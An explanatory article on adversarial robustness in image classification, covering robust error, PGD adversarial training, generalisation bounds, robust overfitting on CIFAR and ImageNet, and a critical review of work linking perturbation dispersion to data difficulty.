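# Adversarial perturbations, data complexity and overfitting in learning theory

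## What do robust error, generalisation and data complexity mean?

A classifier is a function that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to an input, such as a photograph. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier assign the wrong label. In image recognition, the change is often too faint for a person to see. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since found it in speech recognition and question answering.

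The most common defence against adversarial perturbations is adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed examples. It protects the network, but much more on the training examples than on new ones. Learning theory, which studies how performance on a finite sample carries over to unseen data, offers several explanations for this gap. These explanations rely on a few definitions, some of which sound alike but mean different things.

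### Clean error and robust error

The perturbation set of an input x contains every altered input that an adversary may put in its place. For images the usual choice is a ball in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change by its largest effect on any single coordinate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, write it as

B(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε }.

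The CIFAR-10 benchmark, for example, contains 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. At the usual radius of ε = 8/255, the adversary may shift each number up or down by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

Clean error is the probability that the classifier mislabels an unaltered input. Robust error is the probability that it mislabels at least one point in the input's perturbation set:

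robust error of f = P[ some x′ in B(x) has f(x′) ≠ y ],

where (x, y) is a random input with its label. Suppose the inputs are numbers, and the classifier calls everything from 0.2 upward positive and everything below it negative. The data are −1 (negative), 0.4 (positive) and 2 (positive). The classifier gets all three right, so its clean error on them is zero. With ε = 0.5, though, the adversary can slide 0.4 down to −0.1, and the robust error is one third. Robust error never falls below clean error, because x belongs to its own perturbation set.

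The formula compares f(x′) with y, the label of the original input, as most papers do. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) argues for a different definition, under which the classifier errs only if f(x′) differs from the true label of x′. The two definitions agree as long as no allowed perturbation changes the true class, which is a reasonable assumption for changes of a few brightness steps in a photograph. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that when this assumption fails, even the true labelling function can have positive robust error under the usual definition, and that once the perturbation set covers the whole space, the best classifier under that definition gives every input the same label.

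### Training against an adversary

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L measures how badly the network does on one example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside that average:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in B(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attack on a given network, and the outer minimisation is the search for a network that is robust to it. The true data distribution is unknown, so in practice the expectation E becomes an average over the training set.

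For a neural network the inner maximum is hard to compute exactly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeating one step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + λ · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ].

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each coordinate, whether raising it would raise the loss. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every coordinate by λ in the direction that raises the loss. It then applies Π, which moves any coordinate more than ε from its original value back to the nearest allowed value. In *On Robust Overfitting*, Tian and Mao (2023) use ten steps of λ = 2/255 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. A colour value that starts at 100, and whose gradient stays positive, goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108 and stays there for the remaining six steps. Adversarial training alternates between perturbing the current examples against the current network and updating the network on the perturbed examples.

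PGD finds a bad perturbation but not necessarily the worst one, so robust error measured with PGD is a lower bound on the true robust error. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which is decent evidence that gradient-based attacks rarely miss a much worse perturbation. The researchers acknowledged that this result doesn't rule out isolated bad points that these attacks fail to find.

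Theorists usually study a simpler procedure, robust empirical risk minimisation (robust ERM), which picks the classifier in a fixed class with the fewest robust errors on the training set. In the number-line example, if the class is all thresholds, ordinary ERM accepts any threshold above −1 and up to 0.4, since each of these labels the three points correctly. Robust ERM with ε = 0.5 accepts only thresholds above −0.5 and up to −0.1. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, treat robust ERM as the formal version of adversarial training, although it can fail even when the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. Robust ERM idealises practice, because it requires an exact inner maximum and an exact search over the class, and training a network provides neither.

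### From the training set to new data

The generalisation gap is the error (or loss) on new data minus the error on the training data. The robust generalisation gap is the same difference for robust error. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, give accuracies on CIFAR-10 that show both:

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Standard training | Adversarial training |
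|---|---|---|
| Clean images, training set | 100% | 100% |
| Clean images, test set | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Perturbed images, training set | not reported | 100% |
| Perturbed images, test set | 3.5% | 45.8% |

Standard training has a clean gap of 4.8 percentage points. Adversarial training has a clean gap of 12.7 points and a robust gap of 54.2. The network has enough capacity to fit the perturbed training images, but what it learns from them generalises poorly. The size of the gap depends on the data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Schmidt and colleagues reached about 90% robust test accuracy with only a small gap. The gap also depends on when training stops, since on CIFAR-10 robust test error can rise while robust training error is still falling, which is called robust overfitting.

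Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a target error α with high probability. Thresholds are again a simple example. Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the learner places its threshold at the smallest positive example it has seen. Its error exceeds 1% only if no training example landed in the interval of length 0.01 just above the true threshold. With n examples, the probability of this is at most 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 examples are enough for an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

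Sample complexity can be defined for a particular data distribution or for the worst case over all distributions. Results for the two definitions can differ on how much extra data robustness requires without contradicting each other.

In the worst-case version of ordinary learning, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because a threshold can label a single point as positive or negative, but given two points a < b, no threshold labels a as positive and b as negative. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3.

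VC dimension ignores the data. Rademacher complexity takes the actual sample into account, by asking how well the class can match random labels on it. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, define it for a class H and a sample z₁, …, zₙ as

R(H) = (1/n) · E[ max over h in H of σ₁h(z₁) + … + σₙh(zₙ) ],

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss. (Strictly it is a supremum, in case no member attains the maximum.) A class with a single function scores 0, since a fixed function has no way to follow the coins. A class that can produce every pattern of ±1 scores 1. Thresholds on two points can match three of the four coin patterns perfectly and get a sum of 0 on the fourth, so their complexity is (2 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 divided by 2, or 0.75.

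The reason for defining it is a bound. If losses lie between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − p, every classifier in the class satisfies

expected loss ≤ training loss + 2B·R + 3B·√( ln(2/p) / 2n ),

where R is the Rademacher complexity of the losses. Yin and colleagues note that the same inequality holds for robust learning once the worst loss in the perturbation set replaces the ordinary loss throughout. For 50,000 training images, B = 1 and p = 0.05, the last term is only about 0.018. A robust gap of 54 points then has to show up almost entirely in the middle term, which must be at least about 0.52. The inequality gives a ceiling on the gap, however, so a large R does not by itself show that a trained network will generalise badly.

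### Why an adversary does more damage than noise

Neural networks tolerate random noise fairly well but fail under equally small adversarial changes. We can explain most of this difference using linear classifiers, because the inner maximisation has an exact solution for them.

A linear classifier computes a score ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d and predicts its sign. With labels y = ±1, the margin y⟨w, x⟩ is positive exactly when the prediction is right. Adding a perturbation δ changes the margin by the sum of the terms y·wᵢ·δᵢ. The adversary controls each δᵢ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε, and does best by making every term as negative as possible. The choice δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ) achieves this and contributes −ε|wᵢ|. Summing over the coordinates gives

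worst-case margin = y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |w_d|. An input is robustly correct if this number is positive. For w = (3, −1), x = (1, 1) and y = +1, the ordinary margin is 2 and ‖w‖₁ is 4, so the classifier withstands any ε below 0.5 and fails above it.

If independent fair coin tosses, rather than an adversary, set each δᵢ to +ε or −ε, every coordinate still moves by ε, but the terms wᵢδᵢ have mean zero and mostly cancel. Their variances add to ε²(w₁² + … + w_d²), so the typical shift in the score is ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w.

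If all the weights are equal, ‖w‖₁ is √d times ‖w‖₂. For a CIFAR-10 image d is 3,072, so the adversary's shift is about 55 times the random one. If each weight is 1 and ε is 8/255, the adversary moves the score by about 96, and random signs move it by about 1.7. Random noise would then flip the classification of an image with a margin of 10 in fewer than one case in ten million, while an adversary could flip it by changing each colour value by less than one brightness step. Adversarial perturbations are structured in the sense that their signs line up with the weights, or in a network with the gradient of the loss, even though they are no larger than noise in any coordinate.

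The factor of 55 assumes equal weights. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved that for noise drawn uniformly from the ℓ∞ ball, the ratio of the random to the adversarial radius needed to change a label is of order ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. If only one weight is nonzero, the adversary has no advantage. If w points in a random direction, the ratio of norms is about 0.8√d, or 44 for CIFAR-10.

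*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows that random noise must be longer than an adversarial perturbation, by a factor of order √d in Euclidean length, to change the label given by a linear classifier on d-dimensional inputs. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this result to any classifier whose decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, is nearly flat close to the input. Their estimates fitted the deep networks they tested. They also considered an adversary confined to a random subspace of m dimensions, which reduces the factor to √(d/m). When m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10, so a perturbation can be mostly random and still dangerous.

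This arithmetic also explains why training on noise is a poor defence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) compared noise training with adversarial training on MNIST, using a one-step attack that perturbs each pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. An undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. A network trained with random ±ε noise on every pixel misclassified 86.2%, and an adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9%. The last figure makes adversarial training look somewhat more effective than it is, since PGD is a stronger attack than a single step.

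### What "data complexity" can mean

Researchers who call robust learning a harder problem, or the data more complex, may have any of three things in mind.

One meaning of data complexity is sample complexity, the number of examples needed, as defined above. Schmidt and colleagues observed that most work on defences had implicitly assumed that a training set large enough for clean accuracy is also large enough for robust accuracy, and they set out to test this. Sample complexity depends on the distribution, the target error and the learner, so a better learning algorithm can sometimes reduce it.

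Another kind of complexity is that of the function the learner has to fit. A boundary that only separates the data points may be simple, while one that also keeps its distance from them may need a more complicated shape. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with data that a straight line fits almost perfectly until perturbed points are added, after which the fit has to be a staircase. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, distinguishes this complexity from sample complexity and from the computing time that learning takes. Those two describe how hard it is to find a good classifier, not how complex the classifier itself must be, which unlimited data would not change. Function complexity and sample complexity still often increase together, because a more complicated function usually takes more examples to learn.

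Tian and Mao measure a different quantity, which is how hard the perturbed data are to generalise from. At each step of adversarial training, the current network determines how PGD alters each input. The altered inputs and their labels follow a new distribution, which Tian and Mao call the induced distribution. To gauge its difficulty, they freeze the network at that step and perturb both the training and the test images against it. They then train a fresh network on the perturbed training images, without perturbing them further, and record its error on the perturbed test images. The result is specific to that step of that training run, so the same photographs, with the same ε, can yield an easy data set early in training and a hard one later.

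No single accepted measure covers all three. *How Complex is your classification problem?* (Lorena, Garcia and colleagues, 2018) sorts the existing measures in classical machine learning into six families, covering such things as how informative individual features are, whether a flat boundary can separate the classes, and how the classes mix in small neighbourhoods. No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program that reproduces the labels, which could in principle serve as a measure, so people use geometric substitutes. These can mislead. For example, one popular measure, which compares the class averages of each feature, rates two classes on concentric spheres as very complex even though a clean gap separates them. The measures also describe a fixed data set, whereas the induced distribution changes with the network.

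Work on robustness has not settled on a measure either. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers in *It Is All About Data* (2023) and found links between robustness and the number, dimension and density of samples, label noise and the separation between classes, among other properties. Most of the papers analysed one property at a time, although the properties are hard to vary independently. Cutting the dimension, for instance, tends to bring the classes closer together. There is also no standard way to measure the separation between classes on a real data set.

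## What happens when a network is trained for long on adversarial examples?

People usually train ordinary image classifiers for as long as their computing resources allow. Even when a large network fits every training image, its error on test images tends to keep falling, or at worst levels off. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that continuing adversarial training past a certain point made their networks less robust on new images. They named this robust overfitting.

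Their central experiment repeats that of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with ten-step PGD and ε = 8/255. They train a Wide ResNet, a common convolutional architecture, for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. The learning rate, which scales every update to the weights, starts at 0.1 and drops to a tenth of its value at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust test error reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first drop. Over the rest of training, nearly half the total, it rose to 51.4%, although robust training error kept falling.

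The 43.2% error is slightly too low, because Rice and colleagues used the test set to pick the best checkpoint (a saved state of the network). To measure the effect, they trained a smaller network and chose its checkpoint using 1,000 held-out training images. That checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best one, so picking the checkpoint on the test set explains very little of the eight-point rise.

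### Four data sets, two kinds of adversary

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They also tried an ℓ2 adversary, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the change to each colour value. In the table, "best" is the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error, and "final" is an average over the last five epochs.

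| Data set | Adversary | Robust test error, best | Robust test error, final | Rise (points) | Clean test error, best → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 | 10.2% → 10.0% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 | 7.2% → 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 | 13.9% → 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 | 11.3% → 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 | 47.3% → 45.9% |
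| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 | 37.5% → 39.9% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 | 37.0% → 50.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, see below | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 | 40.1% → 63.2% |

On the three smaller data sets the ℓ2 adversary produces less overfitting, but it is also weaker. Shifting all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 128/255. The difference in overfitting may therefore be due more to the strength of the attack than to its geometry.

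The ImageNet rows need more caution. Rice and colleagues continued training networks that others had released, and the results were noisy, with a standard deviation of almost nine points in the final ℓ∞ error. They also give the ℓ2 radius as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places. The direction of the effect is still clear enough, since robust accuracy in the ℓ2 run fell from 37% to about 5%.

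In five of the eight rows, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose. Anyone monitoring only clean test error in those runs would have thought the network was still improving, much as in ordinary training.

### The part played by the learning rate

The rise on CIFAR-10 began soon after the first drop in the learning rate, so the schedule seemed a likely cause. Rice and colleagues tried four smoother schedules, which lowered the rate in small steps, along a straight line or along a curve. Robust overfitting occurred under all four, and the best checkpoint from each was worse than the best from the abrupt schedule.

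In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) kept the learning rate constant during adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and robust test accuracy stayed roughly level until the end. Whenever they cut the rate, early or late, robust overfitting began immediately. Larger cuts, up to a factor of 20, led to more overfitting.

The low learning rate probably matters more than the drop in the rate. On SVHN, Rice and colleagues started at 0.01 instead of 0.1, and robust test error began rising before any drop; with the ℓ2 adversary, it rose from the ninth epoch. They suggest that these runs began below the learning rate at which overfitting becomes possible. Their ℓ∞ network on ImageNet also deteriorated gradually while the learning rate stayed at 0.001.

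Lowering the learning rate lets the network fit perturbed images that it could not fit before. Wang and colleagues collected perturbed training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later versions of the network on them. After epoch 150, the network classified fewer than a quarter of these images correctly if the learning rate had stayed the same, but most of them if it had been lowered.

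Keeping the learning rate high is still a poor way to avoid overfitting, because robust test error reaches its lowest point after the rate drops, then starts rising within a few epochs. In tuning runs on the smaller network, Rice and colleagues found that dropping the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 gave a best robust error of 46.7%, while dropping it only to 0.05 gave 49.3%.

### Other training methods

Robust overfitting also occurs in methods other than plain PGD training. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits the training loss into one term for clean accuracy and another for robustness, so that users can trade one off against the other. Its reported robust test error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 was considered a substantial advance. When Rice and colleagues ran the published code for longer, the robust test error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end.

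The published TRADES code stopped one epoch after the first drop in the learning rate, which is about the best moment to stop. Plain adversarial training with the same architecture, against the same 20-step attack, reached 42.3% at its own best checkpoint. The 43.2% in the table comes from a slightly stronger attack. The apparent advantage of TRADES over plain adversarial training therefore came largely from comparing a network near its peak with one well past it. Any other remedy for robust overfitting has to beat early stopping, which means keeping the best checkpoint.

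Training against a single-step attack, which takes much less compute than PGD, can lead to catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist only the single-step attack, and its accuracy against PGD suddenly falls to nearly zero, even on the training images. Robust overfitting, by contrast, is gradual and shows only on new data. Rice and colleagues also observed it in single-step runs that avoided catastrophic overfitting, with robust error on CIFAR-10 rising from 53.7% to 59.8%.

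### Larger networks

In ordinary deep learning, making a network larger usually helps in the end, which is a reason to doubt that the networks here are simply too large for the data. As a network grows, its test error first falls, then rises around the size at which it can just fit the training set, and then falls again. People often cite this pattern, known as double descent, to explain why very large networks do not overfit badly.

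Rice and colleagues adversarially trained Wide ResNets of many widths and found double descent in robust test error too. Beyond a width factor of 5, wider networks had lower robust error at the end of training. Increasing the factor from 10 to 20, the largest their hardware could handle, lowered the final robust error from 51.4% to 48.8% and the lowest error during training from 43.2% to 41.8%. But the gap between the two only shrank from 8.2 points to 7.0.

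In these experiments, greater width reduced test error, while extra epochs increased it at every width tried. A simple account in terms of complexity doesn't easily explain this difference, because width and longer training both let a network fit its training set more closely, so one would expect them to affect test error similarly. Double descent explains why a larger network can be the better choice, but not why any of these networks gets worse after reaching its best performance.

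### Stronger and weaker adversaries

Adversarial training with ε = 0 is ordinary training, so the effect must fade as the radius shrinks. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 at radii of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. The late decline in robust accuracy was slight at 2/255 and grew with the radius. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, report the same trend over this range and only a marginal decline in ordinary training.

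It would be natural to expect still worse overfitting at larger radii, but Wang and colleagues found an inverted U. As they raised ε from 0 to 20/255, robust overfitting peaked at around 10/255 and then weakened. They increased the number of PGD steps as well, from 0 to 25, so the curve describes the overall strength of the attack and not the radius alone. The measurements by Wei and colleagues agree on the later part of the curve:

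| ε in training | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last | Points lost | Share of best lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 10% |

The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the loss of robust accuracy as a share of its peak. This share hardly changes between 8/255 and 16/255, which makes the decline in the absolute loss look less impressive, since a network that is robust on only 31% of test images has less to lose. Wei and colleagues suggest that the loss shrinks because, under a very strong attack, the network never learns some of the useful features that it would otherwise discard late in training. Their figures are compatible with that explanation, but also with a roughly constant proportional loss.

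### Which images lose their robustness

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, followed individual CIFAR-10 test images from the best checkpoint to the last one, using a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of the Wide ResNet), ε = 8/255 and ten random seeds. Under PGD training, 10.21% of the test images went from robustly correct to incorrect, and 3.30% went the other way. Under TRADES, the figures were 7.32% and 3.72%. Late in training, the network therefore still gained robustness on some images but lost it on two or three times as many, and average robust accuracy shows only the net loss.

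The final network still classified more than 95% of the lost images correctly without perturbation. As Lee and Chung increased the perturbation from zero to 8/255, accuracy on these images fell steeply to almost zero. The near-zero accuracy at 8/255 was guaranteed, because they selected images that the final network gets wrong at that radius. The high accuracy at zero shows that the network still recognises these images, but the decision boundary has moved too close to them. This fits with the clean error, which stays flat or falls in most of the table above.

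Lee and colleagues compared the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images that the network found hardest with the 10,000 it found easiest. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy on the hard images began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall, while accuracy on the easy images did not change. The timing alone is weak evidence that the hard images caused the fall, because they were the ones that still had room to improve. Removing images from the training set is a better test. Removing the 10,000 hardest raised robust test accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, even though it left the network with a fifth less data, while removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it. Removing the hardest images also reduced clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%, so they do help the network classify unperturbed images.

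### What the measurements leave open

These experiments show when robust overfitting happens much better than they show why. A low learning rate lets the network fit the remaining training images, but ordinary networks also do this at a low learning rate, and it rarely harms their performance. An explanation must account for why the same kind of fitting is harmful when the images are adversarial.

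There are several possible explanations for why accuracy on adversarial test images falls late in training. Wang and colleagues argue that the network memorises fragile patterns in the perturbed training images, which an attacker can exploit on test images. Wei and colleagues argue that the network stops relying on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, because using them keeps the training loss above zero. Both accounts predict a decline after the training loss has become small, so the learning curves alone are not enough to choose between them.

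Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, find the existing explanations unsatisfactory and instead study the loss as a function of the weights. They argue that a drop in the learning rate reduces the random jitter of the weights, which at first improves robustness, but that the curvature of the loss then keeps growing, so that even a small jitter raises the loss substantially. This explanation fits the brief improvement and long decline better than most do. However, they derive it from the terms of an upper bound on the robust loss, and the true loss need not follow that bound.

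None of these accounts yet predicts how large the decline will be for a new data set or radius. The induced distribution may also become harder to generalise from as training goes on.

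## How do adversarial perturbations make the training data harder to learn?

The induced distribution changes throughout adversarial training because PGD perturbs the photographs against the current network. Tian and Mao asked whether these perturbed images, treated as an ordinary data set, become harder to learn from as training goes on. If they do, this could help explain why fitting them late in training improves robustness on new images so little.

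### Training a fresh network on the perturbed images

The induced distribution experiment tests each checkpoint separately. A new network trains in the ordinary way on training images perturbed against that checkpoint, and its error on test images perturbed in the same way measures how hard the perturbed data is to learn.

Tian and Mao repeated this for many checkpoints and averaged the results over five runs. For each data set, they kept the new network's architecture and settings the same, so only the perturbations differed between checkpoints. The new network always reached zero training error.

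| Data set | ε | Fresh network's test error, earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 3.6% (epoch 80) | 23.89% (epoch 120) |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 19% (epoch 80) | 48.99% (epoch 120) |
| Reduced ImageNet | 4/255 | 21.65% (epoch 20) | 38.52% (epoch 60) |
| MNIST | 0.3 | low | low |

The reduced ImageNet has ten broad classes, such as "dog" and "truck", with 5,000 training images each. Robust overfitting began earlier on this data set than on CIFAR, and the fresh network's error also rose earlier. On MNIST, robust overfitting did not occur and the fresh network's error did not rise.

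Tian and Mao also varied the weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They tried factors of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. Stronger decay led to a smaller robust generalisation gap and fewer errors in the fresh networks. This is better evidence than the timing alone, because many things change as training goes on. But weight decay also affects many other things in a network, so the experiment doesn't isolate the difficulty of the data as the cause.

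The size of the rise in error is uncertain. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Tian, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, gives 27.68% for epoch 120 on CIFAR-10, while the earlier paper gives 23.89%. The thesis also gives two different figures for epoch 80, 3.6% and 11.38%. Depending on which figures are right, the error grew between about twofold and nearly eightfold from epoch 80 to epoch 120.

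In the thesis, a fresh network trained on images perturbed against the final checkpoint developed a large gap between training and test error within about 20 epochs, and the gap hardly changed when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. Robust overfitting, by contrast, usually begins after the drop. The fresh network seems to have trouble with these images from the start, so training for too long doesn't seem to be the cause.

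### What the experiment measures

An error of 3.6% is about what ordinary networks achieve on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, so perturbations with the full radius of 8/255 don't necessarily make images harder to classify. One possible reason is that PGD uses the correct label to choose each perturbation, for test images as well as training images. The perturbation can therefore contain a clue to the label, which a fresh network could learn to use. As Tian notes, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found evidence that perturbations carry this kind of information when they trained a classifier on deliberately mislabelled adversarial examples and it still did well on unaltered test images. The error may then rise because the clue becomes less consistent, not because the photographs become more confusing.

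Tian and Mao also treat the perturbed training and test images as independent samples from one distribution. This would be correct if the checkpoint were independent of both sets, but it had already trained on the training images. Late in adversarial training, the network resists almost every attack on those images, while attacks on test images succeed about half the time. The perturbations in the two sets may therefore differ in kind. A fresh network could then fail on the test set because of this mismatch, even if neither set were difficult to learn. One could check this by holding back some images from adversarial training, perturbing them against the checkpoint, and training the fresh network on them.

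Even if perturbed data is harder to learn, this may be a result of robust overfitting rather than its cause. Tian and Mao suspect that the network's decision boundary grows more complicated as it memorises perturbed training images, and that this makes later perturbations more varied. Overfitting would then make the data harder to learn, which might worsen the overfitting. We can't tell from the experiment how strong each effect is.

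### Local dispersion

Tian and Mao explain the growing difficulty by how erratic the perturbations are. Take an image x, give it two random shifts ρ and ρ′, each uniform over the ball of radius ε, and run PGD from both starting points. The local dispersion is the average squared distance between the end points:

γ(x) = E ‖Q(x + ρ) − Q(x + ρ′)‖₂²,

where Q gives the end point of PGD, which always lies within ε of x in every coordinate.

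For a linear classifier, the gradient has the same signs everywhere. With ε = 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255, PGD pushes each coordinate to the same edge of the ball from any starting point, so the dispersion is zero. If each coordinate ended at +ε or −ε independently and with equal probability, the dispersion would be 2dε², the largest possible value, which is about 6.0 for a CIFAR-10 image.

Low dispersion should help a network generalise. Suppose a training image and a test image are slightly different versions of the same picture. If PGD moves both to nearly the same place, a network that has learned the first should also classify the second correctly. Learning the first is less useful if PGD moves them far apart.

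The measurements fit this idea. Average dispersion rose during adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the reduced ImageNet, and fell on MNIST. Meanwhile the perturbations became shorter on all four data sets, so their length doesn't track the difficulty of the data. It may seem odd that perturbations can shrink and scatter at once, but a simple identity shows what happens:

mean squared length of the perturbation = squared length of the average perturbation + γ/2.

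If the left side falls while γ rises, the average perturbation, which is the part shared by all starting points around an image, must be getting shorter. Early in training, PGD pushes an image in much the same direction wherever it starts. Later, the direction depends more on the starting point. If the shared part contains the information that predicts the label, a network trained from scratch would have less to learn from at later checkpoints.

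Tian and Mao also report that the directions of the perturbations spread out. This can't be enough to cause robust overfitting, since the directions also spread out on MNIST, where robust overfitting doesn't occur.

### Does the theorem explain the difficulty?

To connect dispersion with generalisation, Tian and Mao prove a bound. Let f be a loss function that takes values up to B and has Lipschitz constant β, meaning that it changes by at most β for each unit of Euclidean distance between inputs. Let γ̄ be the average dispersion and n the number of perturbed training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − p,

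gap ≤ (2β/√n)·√γ̄ + (2β/√n)·ε√d + (2B/√n)·(1 + √(ln(1/p)/2)).

The gap is the difference between the average of f on the sample and its average on new data from the induced distribution. The first term grows with the dispersion. The second depends on the size of the perturbation set, since ε√d is the greatest Euclidean distance a perturbation can move an image. The third accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. The derivation assumes that the real photographs are slightly shifted copies of unseen "anchor" images, and that the shifts don't change the label.

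As printed, the theorem holds for one function f, which must be fixed before anyone sees the sample. In that case a much older result, Hoeffding's inequality, already gives

gap ≤ B·√(ln(2/p)/2n)

for a loss between 0 and B. This involves neither dispersion nor a Lipschitz constant. With n = 50,000, B = 1 and p = 0.05, Hoeffding's bound is 0.006, while the last term of Tian and Mao's bound is 0.020 on its own. For a fixed function, then, the dispersion term only loosens a bound that was already good enough without it.

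Neither inequality applies to the fresh network, because training makes the network depend on the sample. A useful theorem would have to bound the gap for every function in the class at once. Tian restates the result in this form in the thesis, with the same three terms, but the proof contains an error. It introduces random signs, as in the definition of Rademacher complexity, and has to bound the average, over those signs, of the largest sum that any function in the class can achieve. The proof instead averages over the signs for each function separately and then takes the largest average. That quantity can be far smaller because the choice of function can't depend on the signs, and this dependence is what allows a rich class to overfit.

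A counterexample shows the stronger claim is false. Suppose the inputs are uniform over a cube with 3,072 dimensions and sides of length 1, where two random points are almost always about 22.6 apart. Define a function that equals 1 at every training point and falls by 0.1 per unit of distance from the nearest one until it reaches 0. This function has β = 0.1 and B = 1. With 50,000 training points, its average is 1 on the sample and practically 0 on new data, since new points almost never fall within 10 units of a training point. Perturbations of 8/255 move points by less than 2 units, too little to change this result in any important way. The gap between the two averages is therefore about 1, while the claimed bound is at most 0.024. A correct theorem would have to restrict the class of functions further.

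Even if the bound held, it could not account for the size of the effect. Since γ̄ is at most 2dε², the first term is at most √2 times the second. With β and B fixed, going from no dispersion to the maximum would therefore raise the bound by a factor of at most 2.4. The measured changes in dispersion are much smaller. The thesis estimates dispersion on CIFAR-10 by adding Gaussian noise to the images, and its estimates rise from roughly 1.1 to 1.3 with the strongest noise and from 0.12 to 0.22 with the weakest. Because the bound uses the square root of dispersion, its first term would grow by less than a tenth in the first case and by about a third in the second, while the fresh network's error at least doubled.

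So the proof does very little to explain why the fresh networks fail. The case for dispersion rests on its correlation with the networks' error across checkpoints and data sets, and on the plausible idea that scattered perturbations are harder to learn from. Later work could still make that idea precise and prove it.

### Do the labels still fit the perturbed images?

Adversarial training gives each perturbed photograph the label of the original. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that this makes some labels wrong. They treat each image as having a true distribution over labels, since some images are ambiguous. If a perturbation turns an image that is certainly a cat into one that is a cat with probability 90%, then labelling all such images "cat" is like mislabelling about 10% of them. Neural networks that fit wrong labels tend to generalise worse,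 so these wrong labels could explain robust overfitting.

They support the argument with a lower bound on the share of wrong labels. For an adversary that attacks the true label probabilities themselves, the share is, with probability at least 1 − p, no smaller than

(ε/2)·(1 − q)·σ₁/L − (ε²/4)·σ₂ − √(ln(2/p)/2n).

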